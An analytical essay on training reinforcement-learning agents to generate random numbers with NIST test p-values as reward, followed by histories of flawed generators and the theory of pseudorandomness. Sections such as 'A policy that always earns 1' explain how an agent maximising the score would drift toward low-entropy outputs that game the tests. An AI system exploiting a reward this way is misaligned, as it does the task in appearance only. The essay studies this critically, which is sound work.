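Correlation between p-values does affect how widely individual scores scatter. In *Analysis of NIST SP800-22 focusing on randomness of each sequence*, Iwasaki (2017) averaged 162 of the suite's p-values for each sequence, which is almost the same quantity as the reward. If the p-values were independent, these averages would have a mean of one half and a standard deviation of 1/√(162 × 12), or about 0.023. The spread was clearly wider for sequences from the Mersenne Twister and the AES cipher. Iwasaki then removed the correlation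 by building each average from p-values of different sequences, and the spread shrank to nearly the predicted width. A sequence that does well on one test therefore tends to do well on others, so a single high or low score is weak evidence about the generator.

The long-run average is more informative. A source's expected score depends only on how often it produces each possible sequence, and a truly random source produces them all equally often. So all truly random sources have the same expected score, and a source whose expected score is higher or lower is not truly random. This holds even if the tests are badly calibrated and that shared score is 0.33 instead of 0.5. NumPy's generator is not truly random either, but any flaws it has are probably far too subtle to change its average score on 80-bit sequences. If so, an agent that reliably has a higher average score than NumPy's generator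 is not truly random.

Matching the random value of 0.5 would prove little, because a program that alternates between a string that scores 1 and a string that scores 0 has the same average.

### Why the reference is 0.33

NumPy's average of 0.33 is well below 0.5, and chance can't explain the gap. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so the average of 1,000 scores has a standard error of at most 0.016, which puts 0.33 more than ten standard errors below 0.5. Pasqualini and Parton don't explain the low average or list the tests that ran at this length.

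The most likely cause is that the tests are unreliable on such short sequences. Rukhin and colleagues assume sequences of roughly a thousand to ten million bits for many of their tests. They warn that on shorter sequences the approximate distributions used to calculate p-values would be inappropriate, and the exact distributions would often be hard to compute. The frequency test's average p-value over all 80-bit strings is still about 0.50, so other tests must be lowering the average.

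The three 80-bit outputs that Pasqualini and Parton printed support this explanation. The frequency and runs tests are simple enough to recompute from the printed numbers, using the formulas in the NIST manual and the usual eight-bit code for signed integers:

| Published score | Ones out of 80 | Frequency p-value | Runs | Runs p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 37 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.96 |
| 0.57 | 38 | 0.65 | 42 | 0.64 |
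| 0.16 | 35 | 0.26 | 42 | 0.55 |

The first sequence does very well on both tests, but its overall score is only 0.24. Even if all 15 tests in the suite had run, the other 13 would have averaged at most 0.17. This assumes that NistRng, the package that calculated the rewards, follows the manual on these two tests. SAILab's *NIST Test Suite for Random Number Generators*, the project page, describes the package as implementing all the tests in the manual.

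These three sequences are weak evidence that, at 80 bits, some tests give very low p-values to sequences with no obvious flaws. If a third of the tests failed every random sequence and the rest behaved ideally, the average would be 0.33, though many other combinations would give the same figure. Under such a reward, an agent gains by finding the unusual sequences that the faulty tests accept, which a random source would seldom produce.

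The three published scores average 0.32, slightly less than NumPy's 0.33. They are too few and too scattered to give a reliable average, so they neither support nor contradict the claim that the agents did better than NumPy on average during training.

### A policy that always earns 1

The frequency test on 100 bits shows what happens when an agent maximises a p-value completely. The p-value is 1 only if the sequence has exactly 50 ones, and the share of all 100-bit strings that do is

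C(100, 50) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 positions out of 100. A random source gets a perfect score about 8% of the time and averages about 0.50. A policy that gets a perfect score every time never produces the other 92% of strings.

Suppose the policy picks among the balanced strings with equal probability, which is the most random way to earn 1 every time. The first 99 bits then determine the last one, which must be 0 if they include 50 ones and 1 if they include 49. An observer who has seen only the first 98 bits can still guess the 99th correctly about three times in four, because about half the time those 98 already include all 50 ones or all 50 zeros, which determines both remaining bits. Ten balanced sequences in a row are also strong evidence that the source isn't random, since a random source would produce them about once in a hundred billion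 attempts.

The damage is small when measured by entropy. A random 100-bit string has 100 bits of entropy, and a random balanced string has about 96.3. So an agent can raise its average on this test from 0.50 to 1 while losing less than 4% of its output's entropy, and the output would still look random to a person.

But the reward gives the agent no reason to stop there, since always writing 0101… earns just as much with no entropy at all. The average score of a policy is

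Σ P(x) · s(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the policy produces the sequence x, s(x) is the score of that sequence, and the sum runs over all sequences. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the best possible policy produces only the highest-scoring sequence, or chooses among several if they tie. The formula contains no term for variety.

Pasqualini and Parton write in their introduction to reinforcement learning that an optimal policy is "essentially deterministic" and can vary only among equally good actions. In their conclusions, however, they attribute the variety of their generators to many optimal policies that act at random. Equally good actions can provide some variety, but less than one might expect from the number of possible action sequences, because an agent that edits bits can set them in many different orders and end up with the same bit sequence. Much of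 the variety in the published outputs probably remains because training stopped well short of the optimum.

Pasqualini's thesis likens the reward in this task to that of a shortest-path problem, in which an agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. That comparison suits a search for one high-scoring sequence. But a source's randomness lies in how often it produces each sequence, and a reward that scores one sequence at a time doesn't measure that.

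### When a fit is too good

Long before anyone used p-values as rewards, statisticians were suspicious of results that fit a theory too well. The best-known case is Gregor Mendel's experiments on heredity in peas. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), the statistician Ronald Fisher compared Mendel's counts with the ratios his theory predicts. In one experiment, Mendel reported 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1 where theory predicts 3 to 1. One result that close is unremarkable, but Mendel's counts were that close repeatedly.

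Fisher added up the squared deviations from the predictions, each scaled so that chance alone would contribute about 1. Chance should have produced a total of around 84, but Mendel's was less than 42. According to Fisher, a fit that good would occur by luck about 7 times in 100,000. He suspected that an assistant who knew what Mendel expected had adjusted the counts. Scholars have argued about the explanation ever since, but this kind of argument is standard. Chance produces a certain amount of deviation, so data with too little of it probably came from some other process.

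Donald Knuth applied the same idea to random number generators in the second volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*, first published in 1969. He used a chi-square test, which adds up squared deviations in a similar way, and rejected results in the most extreme 1% at either end, so output could fail for being too uneven or too even. He treated results between 1% and 5% from either end as suspect.

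Under Knuth's rule, p-values of 0.995 and 0.005 are equally bad, but the average NIST score used to reward the trained agents gives almost full marks for 0.995 and nothing for 0.005. This scoring matches a literal reading of the NIST manual's remark that a sequence with a p-value of 1 appears perfectly random. One p-value near 1 means little, but an agent that learns to produce them regularly is producing the kind of overly close fit that made Fisher suspicious of Mendel's data.

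### Where the randomness comes from

The agents' output varies because random draws select each action. The reward does not account for this variety, since the highest-scoring policy needs no randomness. Pasqualini and Parton do not name the generator that makes the draws.

In their later design, the agent appends blocks of N bits, so we can say exactly what the policy contributes. If the policy makes all 2^N blocks equally likely at every step, the finished sequence is as random as the generator used to sample the blocks. With such a policy, an agent that appends 100 blocks of 10 bits produces 1,000 uniform random bits without having learned anything.

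No policy can do better than that. If the draws are truly random, the entropy of the finished sequence is

H = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T ≤ T · N

where H_t is the average uncertainty about block t for someone who knows the seed and all the earlier blocks. The total reaches its limit, here 1,000 bits, only if all blocks are equally likely at every step. Any other policy makes the output more predictable. A conventional generator stretches a short seed into a long sequence, but this one can't put out more randomness than it takes in through the draws.

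The design has one other random input, the starting seed, which Pasqualini and Parton drew from a normal distribution, with N numbers per seed. The seed gives the agent something different to react to in each episode, but a policy can ignore it, and the reward doesn't discourage this.

If an appending agent scores higher on average than it would by choosing with equal probabilities, the score is a distinguisher, because anyone can tell the agent's outputs from random ones by averaging the score over enough of them. How much randomness the agent loses depends on how it raises the score, as the balanced strings and the alternating string show.

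Pasqualini and Parton used random agents to compare their two designs, but they did not compare a trained appending agent with a random one writing sequences of the same length. The random agents' scores could have served as a reference for random output at each length, and a higher score for the trained agent would have shown that its output was no longer uniform.

With blocks of two bits, the agent did not learn to raise its score. On this view, it may still have been a better source of random bits than the agents that learned, if its probabilities stayed close to equal. That they did is a guess.

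The earlier design, in which the agent edits a fixed sequence, better supports the optimistic reading. An untrained agent that starts from all zeros leaves too few ones. To improve, it has to write more of them, which makes its output more like a random sequence. A higher score can therefore reflect real progress until it reaches the average for random sequences. Gains beyond that average make the output less like a random sequence, and the reward doesn't mark where this begins.

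### Scores without a reference

The scores for longer sequences are harder to interpret because there is no published average for random sequences of the same length. The three 1,000-bit outputs scored 0.40, 0.43 and 0.53, an average of 0.45. If the tests behaved ideally at that length, random sequences would average 0.5, and these scores would be close to normal. If random sequences still averaged as low as 0.35, the scores would suggest that the agent had moved well away from random output.

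The comparison by Park and colleagues on 800-bit sequences has the same problem. Their generator averaged 0.509 and the earlier method 0.470. Their generator would be closer to random if random sequences average 0.50, but if the random average is 0.47, the earlier method would match it and their higher score would be further from random.

Their best test score, 0.522, is also only slightly higher than their average. Scores of single sequences from a random source would normally vary much more, as the three 1,000-bit scores do, so these figures are probably averages over batches of sequences. If they were scores of single sequences, such consistency would be suspicious.

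### What the results leave open

The biggest gap in Pasqualini and Parton's results is the lack of held-out tests. They used the NIST suite both to train their agents and to judge them, so their scores don't show whether the agents improved generally or only on those tests. Almardeny and colleagues did report results on held-out tests for their entropy-guided agent.

A breakdown of the scores would also have helped, because an average of 0.5 can come from p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, or from half the tests giving 1 and the other half 0. A second-level test on the p-values from many sequences would distinguish the two cases. The researchers had the data for this, since they averaged the rewards over batches of 1,000 or 2,000 episodes. They also didn't report how often an agent repeated a sequence, or how evenly its final policy spread probability over the possible actions. Either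 would have shown directly how much variety training had removed.

The choice of seeds is a further limitation. Rukhin and colleagues consider it inadequate to test a generator on output from a single seed, and all three published 80-bit sequences came from seed 0.

In their defence, Pasqualini and Parton wanted to find out whether an agent could learn the task at all, and said they were not trying for the best possible result. Their experiments answered that question, because several agents learned to raise the score they were given. They never claimed that their generators' output was more random than that of a truly random source. The NIST manual also makes it easy to mistake a high p-value for a mark of quality.

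The published outputs also show no sign that an agent had settled on an obvious pattern. Their scores are far below 1, and the three 80-bit sequences all pass the frequency and runs tests without being suspiciously even. If the agents had begun to exploit the reward, they had not got very far, possibly because they were hard to train.

Pasqualini's thesis criticises the reward for arriving only once per episode. More frequent rewards would make an agent better at pursuing the same maximum. The thesis opens with a complaint that machine learning researchers spend too much effort competing over the last decimal place of a benchmark.

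## Generators that passed the tests and failed anyway

Pasqualini and Parton judged their agents with the same tests they had used to train them. Other generators have passed respected tests and still given wrong or insecure results, though few had been tuned to pass. In most of these cases, the tests happened not to cover the defect, and people discovered it only when they used the numbers in a way that it affected. Tuning a generator to a battery of tests is different because it removes the defects those tests can reveal and leaves the others in place.

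### RANDU

The most notorious failure is RANDU, a linear congruential generator that IBM supplied in the 1960s. It starts from an odd seed and has no added constant:

x → 65,539·x mod 2³¹

IBM chose these constants for speed. In binary, 65,539 has only three ones (2¹⁶ + 2 + 1), so a computer can replace the multiplication with shifts and additions. *Random Number Generation and Testing* (1959), an IBM manual for programmers, had recommended multipliers of this kind. It also advised choosing one near the square root of the modulus and, for the longest possible period, 3 above or below a multiple of 8. RANDU's multiplier fits this advice, though it is somewhat larger than the square root, about 46,000.

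RANDU's single values and successive pairs cover their range fairly evenly, but its triples do not. Take three successive values x₁, x₂ and x₃. Since 65,539 = 2¹⁶ + 3, two steps multiply the first value by the square of that number:

x₃ = (2¹⁶ + 3)²·x₁ = (2³² + 6·2¹⁶ + 9)·x₁ (mod 2³¹)

The 2³² is a multiple of 2³¹, so it drops out. The rest equals 6·(2¹⁶ + 3) − 9, which gives

x₃ = 6x₂ − 9x₁ (mod 2³¹)

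Each value is therefore 6 times the last one minus 9 times the one before, modulo 2³¹. Dividing three consecutive values by 2³¹ gives outputs u, v and w between 0 and 1, for which 9u − 6v + w is always a whole number. This expression must lie between −6 and 10, so it has only 15 possible values, from −5 to 9. Each defines a plane, so the triples, plotted as points in a cube, all lie on 15 parallel planes. With this modulus, a generator's triples could occupy as many as 2,344 planes.

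After 0.1 and 0.2, for example, RANDU's next output is always 0.3. Neighbouring planes are about 0.09 apart, and no points ever fall between them. One of the first uses listed in IBM's manual is estimating a volume by scattering random points in a cube. The manual says the points need not be truly random as long as they cover the cube evenly, but RANDU's triples do not cover it evenly.

Researchers had noticed the defect by 1963, but RANDU spread anyway. Donald Knuth, quoted by Cook, recalls that most of the world's computers commonly used this "truly horrible" generator in the late 1960s. Many simulation results from the early 1970s are suspect as a result, and some Fortran compilers still included RANDU in 1999. IBM had picked its constants for convenience, not to pass tests, and tests on single values and pairs could not reveal the flaw.

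### Wrong answers in a physics simulation

By about 1990, physicists had new generators that had very long periods, did better on tests and did not produce such planes. *Good Generators Give Wrong Answers* (James, 1993) recalls that experts believed these generators were better in every way, although the period was the only property anyone understood precisely.

*Monte Carlo simulations* (Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong, 1992) showed that this belief was mistaken. The paper studied the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets, or spins, that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. According to *The Bias of Random-Number Generators* in Science News, Ferrenberg was preparing to simulate a three-dimensional grid and first tested his program on a two-dimensional one, because physicists know the exact answer for it. The program's answer was wrong. When he switched to an older generator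 with well-known defects, the result was much closer to the exact answer.

The team then compared five generators on a 16 × 16 grid, with five to ten runs of ten million updates each and three different algorithms for updating the spins. Murdoch (1993), in *Re: Nonrandom Random Numbers?*, summarised the results for an internet discussion group on statistics. Three of the generators show the pattern:

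| Generator | Wolff algorithm | Swendsen-Wang algorithm | Metropolis algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential (older type) | correct | acceptable | off by more than 13 standard errors |
| R250 (newer type) | biased | off by 6 standard errors | acceptable |
| Subtract-with-carry (newer type) | biased | off by 4 standard errors | acceptable |

With the Wolff algorithm, every generator except the congruential one gave a value for at least one quantity that was between 3 and 100 standard errors off. The errors were only about one part in ten thousand, so they would have been very hard to notice without an exact answer for comparison. None of the five generators gave correct results with all three algorithms. Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong concluded that researchers must test each new algorithm together with its generator, "regardless of the tests which the generator has passed".

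Vattulainen, Kankaala and colleagues reported in *Hidden Errors in Simulations and the Quality of Pseudorandom Numbers* that they had run an array of statistical tests on R250 and the congruential generator and found no particular weakness in either. Two further tests, which checked each of the 31 bits separately, also found nothing wrong with either generator as long as R250 had a good starting state. The congruential generator did show a regular pattern when they plotted its output, yet of the two, only it gave the right answer with the Wolff algorithm.

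*Entropy of pseudo-random-number generators* (Mertens and Bauke, 2004) explained why. R250 computes each number from the ones 103 and 250 steps earlier. It compares those two bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, an operation called exclusive-or (XOR).

The Wolff algorithm grows clusters of aligned spins. For each candidate spin, it draws a number between 0 and 1 and adds the spin to the cluster if the number is below a threshold. A cluster stops growing when no candidates are left, which usually happens after an unusually large share of high numbers. The last numbers drawn for a cluster therefore tend to be high, even if they come from a perfect source.

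Suppose the threshold is one half, so a number is high if its first bit is 1, and suppose 60% of the numbers near the end of a cluster are high. When R250 combines two of them, the new number is high only if their first bits differ, which happens with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The next cluster therefore grows slightly too large. With a truly random source, the new number would be high 50% of the time, whatever came before. The congruential generator comes close to this because it multiplies by 16,807, which spreads even a narrow range of values across the whole interval.

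Ordinary tests examine the numbers in the order they are generated. In the Wolff algorithm, the numbers determine where a cluster ends, so the simulation accidentally served as a held-out test and exposed a correlation that the ordinary tests had missed.

Generators of this type with longer lags, such as 1,063 and 1,279 steps, do better because they less often combine two numbers from the end of a cluster. Mertens and Bauke consider this a fragile remedy, because a designer can always lengthen the lags until a given test no longer detects the correlation, while the rule remains as weak as before. A designer who did so would be tuning the generator to the test. The designers of generators like R250 chose the lags for theoretical reasons, such as a long period, and the tests happened to miss the defect. For a related generator that adds the two earlier numbers, multiplying the sum by 5 made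 the errors practically disappear.

### The Mersenne Twister

The Mersenne Twister, published in 1998, is still the default generator in Python and in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. It has a period of 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1, and its outputs are evenly spread in up to 623 dimensions. But here too, each output bit is the XOR of some of the bits in the generator's starting state.

Tests of linear complexity can detect this. They find the shortest rule that computes each bit of a sequence as the XOR of certain earlier bits. The linear complexity is the number of earlier bits that must be stored to apply the rule. For a random sequence, it is about half the sequence's length. For a sequence made by taking the bit at the same position in each of the Mersenne Twister's outputs, it can never exceed 19,937, the number of bits in the generator's state.

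A random sequence of 400,000 bits has a linear complexity of about 200,000, so the difference between the two sources is unmistakable at that length. The linear complexity test in the NIST suite can't detect the flaw because it uses blocks of at most 5,000 bits, and at 5,000 bits the expected value is about 2,500 for either source. BigCrush uses much longer sequences.

In *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies*, Antunes (2025) ran BigCrush on several generators, using 896 streams with different seeds for each. The original Mersenne Twister and PyTorch's version failed both linear complexity tests on every stream. NumPy's version consistently failed only one of them, which Antunes found puzzling. The flaw comes from the generator's design and appears to have little practical effect on simulations, probably because few of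 them depend on XOR relations among thousands of outputs. It does rule the generator out for cryptography, because linear relations make the output predictable.

### The generators in NIST's own manual

In cryptography, a defect that most users would never notice can make a generator insecure, because attackers look for it. The NIST manual describes nine reference generators for use with its test suite. *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* (Saarinen, 2022) reviewed them and found none secure by modern standards, although many pass the suite. Three have flaws in particular bits that an attacker could find without advanced mathematics.

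One of the three generators squares a 512-bit number modulo a prime p and outputs the whole result, which is always smaller than p. Saarinen gives the resulting bias in the first bit as about 0.596, but that figure is the ratio of p to 2⁵¹². If the values are evenly spread below p, the bias is larger, and the first bit is 0 with probability 0.5/0.596, or about 84%.

Saarinen wrote that the suite did not seem to detect this. The bias may be too diluted, since it is noticeable only in the first few bits of each block of 512. In a sequence of a million bits, the surplus of zeros would be about two standard deviations on the frequency test, so about two sequences in three would pass. A tester could easily miss the flaw with a single sequence but should find it with 100.

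Another reference generator replaces x with 2x² + 3x + 1 modulo 2⁵¹². The result is odd when x is even and even when x is odd, so the last bit alternates from block to block. The frequency test can't detect this pattern.

The generator that cubes its last value modulo 2⁵¹² has a longer cycle of the same kind. The lowest byte of each 64-byte block repeats after 16 blocks, so the same byte recurs every 1,024 bytes, or about 120 times in a million bits. Saarinen says that statistical tests ought to detect this, but the suite does not. A simple test could detect it by comparing each byte with the one 1,024 places earlier. In random data the two would match about 0.4% of the time, but here they match about 2%.

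Nothing suggests that anyone tuned these generators to the suite, so their flaws are also defects that the tests missed. Saarinen's more basic objection is that no test of the output can show whether the seed is secret. Standard encryption algorithms pass the suite even with a publicly known seed, which lets anyone compute the entire output. Good physical sources of randomness, on the other hand, would usually fail the suite because their raw output is somewhat uneven, although designers who understand the unevenness can correct for it.

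Saarinen wrote his review as a comment on NIST's January 2022 proposal to revise the document. He urged NIST to withdraw the document instead, calling it "not just irrelevant but actively harmful" because it gives people false confidence in insecure systems. NIST no longer used the suite when it validated cryptographic generators itself, but companies and researchers still cited passing results as evidence of security.

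On 19 April 2022, NIST (2022) announced that it would go ahead with the revision. The new version is meant to clarify the purpose of the suite, "in particular rejecting its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators". NIST also planned to address second-level tests, shorter sequences and the dependence between tests, but had not yet started a draft. The news list on NIST's *Random Bit Generation* page, last updated in December 2025, still showed no draft. The 2010 version, whose full title includes "for Cryptographic Applications", therefore remained in place.

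### Generators in machine learning software

Machine learning programs use random numbers to set a network's initial weights, shuffle the training data and switch off parts of the network during training. TensorFlow uses the Philox generator by default, and NumPy uses one from the PCG family. *Parallel random numbers* (Salmon, Moraes and colleagues, 2011) introduced Philox and reported that all the generators it presented pass BigCrush. PCG's designer made a similar claim.

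In Antunes's tests, about 30% of the streams from each generator failed at least one BigCrush test, which Antunes says challenges these claims. But chance accounts for nearly all the failures. A perfect source would fail each of about 160 statistics 0.2% of the time, for an average of 0.32 failures per stream. PCG averaged 0.32 to 0.33, and Philox 0.33 to 0.38, depending on the implementation. Antunes makes a similar calculation and then counts only p-values more extreme than 10⁻¹⁵ as failures. By that standard, the original versions of PCG and Philox had none.

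A few failures remained under the stricter threshold. TensorFlow's Philox had 35 across its 896 streams, and the Mersenne Twister versions in PyTorch and NumPy had some beyond the expected linear complexity failures. Antunes traces these to two tests called SerialOver, which the original programs passed. The p-values are too small to be due to chance. The most likely cause is how the frameworks seed and deliver their numbers, or how the experiment collected them.

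*Assessing the Stochastic Properties of Modern Pseudo-Random Generators for Parallel Computing* (Wartel and Hill, 2026) tested six generators on more than a thousand streams each, using over 4.5 years of computing time. Depending on the generator, between 68% and 73% of the BigCrush runs passed, compared with about 73% expected by chance. The six designs span two decades and belong to different families, yet their failures were concentrated in the same few tests, which suggests that the failures come more from the tests than from the generators. Some BigCrush tests return several statistics and so have more chances to fail, and some may be slightly inaccurate, like those in the NIST and Dieharder batteries. None of the six generators failed at the 10⁻¹⁵ threshold.

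Wartel and Hill nevertheless advise users with sensitive simulations to pick streams that passed BigCrush. If the failures were bad luck, this is a mild form of tuning, because the chosen streams are no more random than the rejected ones. Discarding three streams in ten does very little harm, since it removes only about half a bit of entropy from the choice of seed. But the user gains nothing, and BigCrush is no longer a held-out test for the streams that remain.

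They also suspect that the designers of PCG and of an older generator, MRG32k3a, may have chosen their constants with BigCrush in mind. That would be tuning too, but they offer no direct evidence, and MRG32k3a appeared in 1999, eight years before the paper that presented TestU01. They recommend against PCG for another reason. It does well on the tests, but others have reported weaknesses that matter when programs use it intensively, including for parallel work. BigCrush tests one stream at a time, so it can't show whether two streams resemble each other.

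Philox's test results have no bearing on its security. *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, December 2025) reported that Philox and a related generator, Threefry, are vulnerable to practical, low-cost attacks. This does not contradict what Philox's designers said about its test results, since they never offered it for cryptography. But Alich and colleagues warn that applications that seemed harmless often turn out to need security. They recommend cryptographically strong generators for all uses, and present one that has a negligible effect on overall AI workloads.

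A survey of machine learning frameworks, *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026), suggests that the concern is realistic. The survey found software that takes its seed from a fixed string or the system clock, and software that uses an ordinary generator for differential privacy. Differential privacy hides individual people's data by adding random noise to calculations, and the protection fails if an outsider can predict the noise.

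In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2024) deliberately altered a generator so that it falsified a measurement of how well a model resists manipulated inputs. The tests that NIST suggests did not detect the change.

### When a missed defect matters

Whether a defect does harm depends on how the generator is used. In *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results in stochastic simulations*, Antunes (2025) ran the same programs with seven generators, 30 times each. The worst generator had RANDU's multiplier and modulus, and failed 125 of the 144 statistics in the Crush battery. Two other linear congruential generators failed 21 and 5. The remaining four were the Mersenne Twister, PCG, Philox and the C language's standard generator.

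One program simulated an epidemic. Another trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. A third trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart. The agent scored one point for each step the pole stayed up, up to a maximum of 500.

| Generator | Epidemic | Digits recognised | Average score for balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDU | peak shifted in height and timing | 94.4% | 9 |
| Two better congruential generators | normal | about 97.4% | about 72 |
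| The other four | normal | about 97.4% | 285 to 328 |

RANDU harmed the results of all three programs, but in the first two, a generator that failed 21 Crush statistics did as well as one that failed none. Antunes concludes that above a certain quality, the choice of generator makes little difference to most applications.

The balancing task is an exception that the test results don't fully explain. The two better congruential generators both scored about 72, although one failed four times as many Crush statistics as the other. The Mersenne Twister, which also fails some tests, scored around 300. Perhaps this program depends on a property that all the congruential generators lack, or perhaps the way it seeds them or converts their output puts them at a disadvantage.

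Antunes also tried a second digit-recognition program, written in C++, and found no significant effect from any generator, including RANDU. But the program's average accuracy varied from 79% to 87%, with a wide spread between runs, so a loss of three percentage points, like the one in the first program, could easily have gone unnoticed.

Larger errors have occurred in chemistry. Antunes cites a 2011 study in which a standard linear congruential generator inflated the simulated volume of one molecular system by up to 87%, compared with better generators. An error of one part in ten thousand, like the one Ferrenberg found, would not show up in thirty runs of an epidemic model. He could detect it because he knew the exact answer and his runs were long enough to measure the difference.

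## What a fixed set of tests can prove

Many generators have passed respected tests and then failed in ways those tests did not cover. Cryptographers avoid this problem by calling a generator pseudo-random only if it passes every test that a computer could run in a reasonable time, including tests nobody has thought of yet. They can sometimes prove that a generator meets this standard, but no experiment can establish it.

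### Every efficient test

A distinguisher D reads a string and answers 1 or 0. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* and other works on the subject measure its success by its advantage, the difference between how often it answers 1 for the generator's output and how often it does so for truly random strings:

Adv(D) = | Pr[D(generator output) = 1] − Pr[D(random string) = 1] |

A distinguisher that answers 1 only for balanced strings, those with exactly 50 ones, has an advantage of 0.92 against the source that produces only balanced 100-bit strings. It answers 1 for all of the source's strings and for about 8% of random strings. A distinguisher that looks only at the first bit has no advantage.

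In *Pseudorandom Generators*, Goldreich (2008) requires every efficient distinguisher to have a negligible advantage. A distinguisher is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the seed, and its advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in that length. With a seed of k bits, 2^−k is negligible and 1/k³ is not; at k = 100, they are about 10⁻³⁰ and one in a million. An efficient distinguisher can repeat an experiment only a polynomial number of times, which is too few to make a negligible advantage noticeable. The output of a generator that meets this standard is computationally indistinguishable from random.

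The definition must be limited to efficient tests, because a test that tries every seed can detect the output of any generator. For a 128-bit seed, that would take about 3 × 10³⁸ runs of the generator. The definition still allows a test to run much longer than the generator, as long as its running time is polynomial.

This standard covers applications as well as tests. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of quicksort, a sorting algorithm that makes random choices. If the algorithm ran measurably slower with a generator's numbers than with truly random ones, timing it would be an efficient distinguisher. The Ising simulation that gave wrong answers with R250 was a distinguisher in the same sense.

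### From predicting one bit to passing every test

Efficient distinguishers can look for many kinds of pattern, but in 1982 Andrew Yao proved that ruling out one kind of distinguisher, the next-bit predictor, is enough to rule out all efficient ones. A next-bit predictor reads the output up to some point and guesses the next bit. If no efficient predictor does better than a coin toss by more than a negligible margin at any position, then no efficient distinguisher has more than a negligible advantage.

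Conversely, MIT's *Lecture 3* explains that anyone with a good predictor can easily use it as a distinguisher by answering "generator" when the prediction is right and "random" when it is wrong.

Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* uses a hybrid argument for the harder direction. Suppose a distinguisher A has advantage ε on outputs of m bits. Let P₀ to P_m be m + 1 sources, where P_i takes its first i bits from the generator and the rest from coin tosses, so P₀ is truly random and P_m is the generator. The probability that A outputs 1 changes by ε between P₀ and P_m. Since there are m steps between them, at least one step changes the probability by ε/m or more.

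At that step, the two neighbouring sources differ in only one respect: bit i + 1 comes from a coin toss in P_i and from the generator in P_{i+1}. Suppose A answers 1 more often for P_{i+1}. To predict the bit, take the first i bits of the output, choose a value u for the next bit by tossing a coin, fill in the rest with more coin tosses and run A. If A answers 1, predict u, and otherwise predict the opposite. This prediction is right with probability at least

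1/2 + ε/m

For an output length m of a million bits and an advantage ε of 0.1, the predictor's edge, ε/m, is only one in ten million. But m is polynomial in the seed length, so if ε is not negligible, ε/m isn't either.

The Stanford page summarizes the theorem as "The next-bit test is universal", but no one could run this as a single test, because it requires every efficient algorithm to fail at predicting the next bit. For example, a predictor that only repeats the previous bit does about as well as a coin toss on the balanced strings, but one that counts the ones succeeds.

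### How little randomness fifteen tests require

A source can do well on all the NIST tests with very little randomness, as a counting argument shows.

Draw M truly random strings, store them in a list, and let the source pick one at random each time. Take any yes-or-no property, such as a frequency p-value below 0.01. The share of stored strings with that property will probably be close to its true probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of missing by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2Mε²). For N properties, the chance of missing on at least one is at most N times that, which is less than 1 when

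M > ln(2N) / (2ε²)

So at least one list of this size must match a truly random source on all N properties to within ε.

For each of the suite's 161 separate results, the second-level tests check whether a sequence passes and which of ten bins its p-value falls into. That makes 11 properties per result, or 1,771 in all. A list of about 164,000 strings is enough to match how often truly random strings have each property, to within half a percentage point. A source that picks a string at random from this list needs less than 18 bits of randomness, however long the strings are. Most lists of this size will match much more closely than the bound guarantees, so the source should pass the second-level tests on 1,000 sequences about as often as a truly random one.

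But about three pairs of those 1,000 sequences would be identical. Truly random million-bit sequences would almost never repeat, but the NIST suite does not compare sequences with each other. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because doubling the number of tests adds only about 14,000 strings to the list.

### Proofs for limited classes of tests

Some generators come with a proof that they pass every test in an infinite but limited class. Goldreich describes a family of them whose simplest member can be worked out by hand. Choose a prime p and two random numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, then output

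a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, … (mod p)

for fewer than p steps. With p = 101, a = 20 and b = 33, the output begins 53, 86, 18, 51. Any two outputs are uniform and independent, because every pair of values comes from exactly one choice of a and b. No test that looks at only two outputs can have any advantage, however much computing power it uses.

A test of three consecutive outputs detects the pattern, because each output is twice the previous one minus the one before that. RANDU had a similar flaw, with multipliers of 6 and −9 instead of 2 and −1. Goldreich's general version starts from t random numbers and makes any t outputs independent, but those t outputs determine all the others.

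Other generators pass every test that uses only a small amount of memory, and the proof needs no unproven assumption. This result is useful because such tests include the frequency and runs tests, which a program can perform by reading the sequence once and keeping a few totals.

Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson designed generators to pass a much larger class of tests, all those up to a given size. They start from a function that small circuits can't compute reliably and apply it to many subsets of the seed's bits. Each subset gives one output bit, and any two subsets share few bits.

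The aim was to remove randomness from algorithms rather than to keep secrets. An algorithm can run once with the output from each of the 2^k seeds and take the majority answer. This already takes time exponential in k, so the generator may take exponential time too, which lets it run longer than the tests it has to pass. Goldreich's definition requires that every circuit whose size is at most the square of the output length have an advantage below 1/6 in telling the output from random bits. If such a generator can stretch its seed to a length exponential in k, every yes-or-no problem that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time without randomness.

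A somewhat larger test defeats these generators by trying every seed and looking for a match. For a fast cryptographic generator, that search is infeasible. But a Nisan–Wigderson generator may take exponential time to run once, so the search takes only polynomially longer than the generator itself.

### A universal test that no program can run

In the 1960s Per Martin-Löf showed that a single test can, in theory, cover all computable ones. For finite strings, *Randomness tests* expresses it as a randomness deficiency:

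d(x) = n − C(x)

where n is the length of the string x, and C(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given n. Fewer than one string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself, so a deficiency of 20 corresponds to a p-value of about one in a million.

The test is universal because any rare, computable property makes a string compressible. If only one string in 2^100 fails some test, a program can identify such a string by describing the test and giving the string's position in the list of failures. That position takes 100 bits fewer than the string. The description of the test adds some bits back, so the universal test is as sensitive as any other only up to a constant. For a p-value of 0.01, the position is less than 7 bits shorter than the string, and the description could easily be longer than that.

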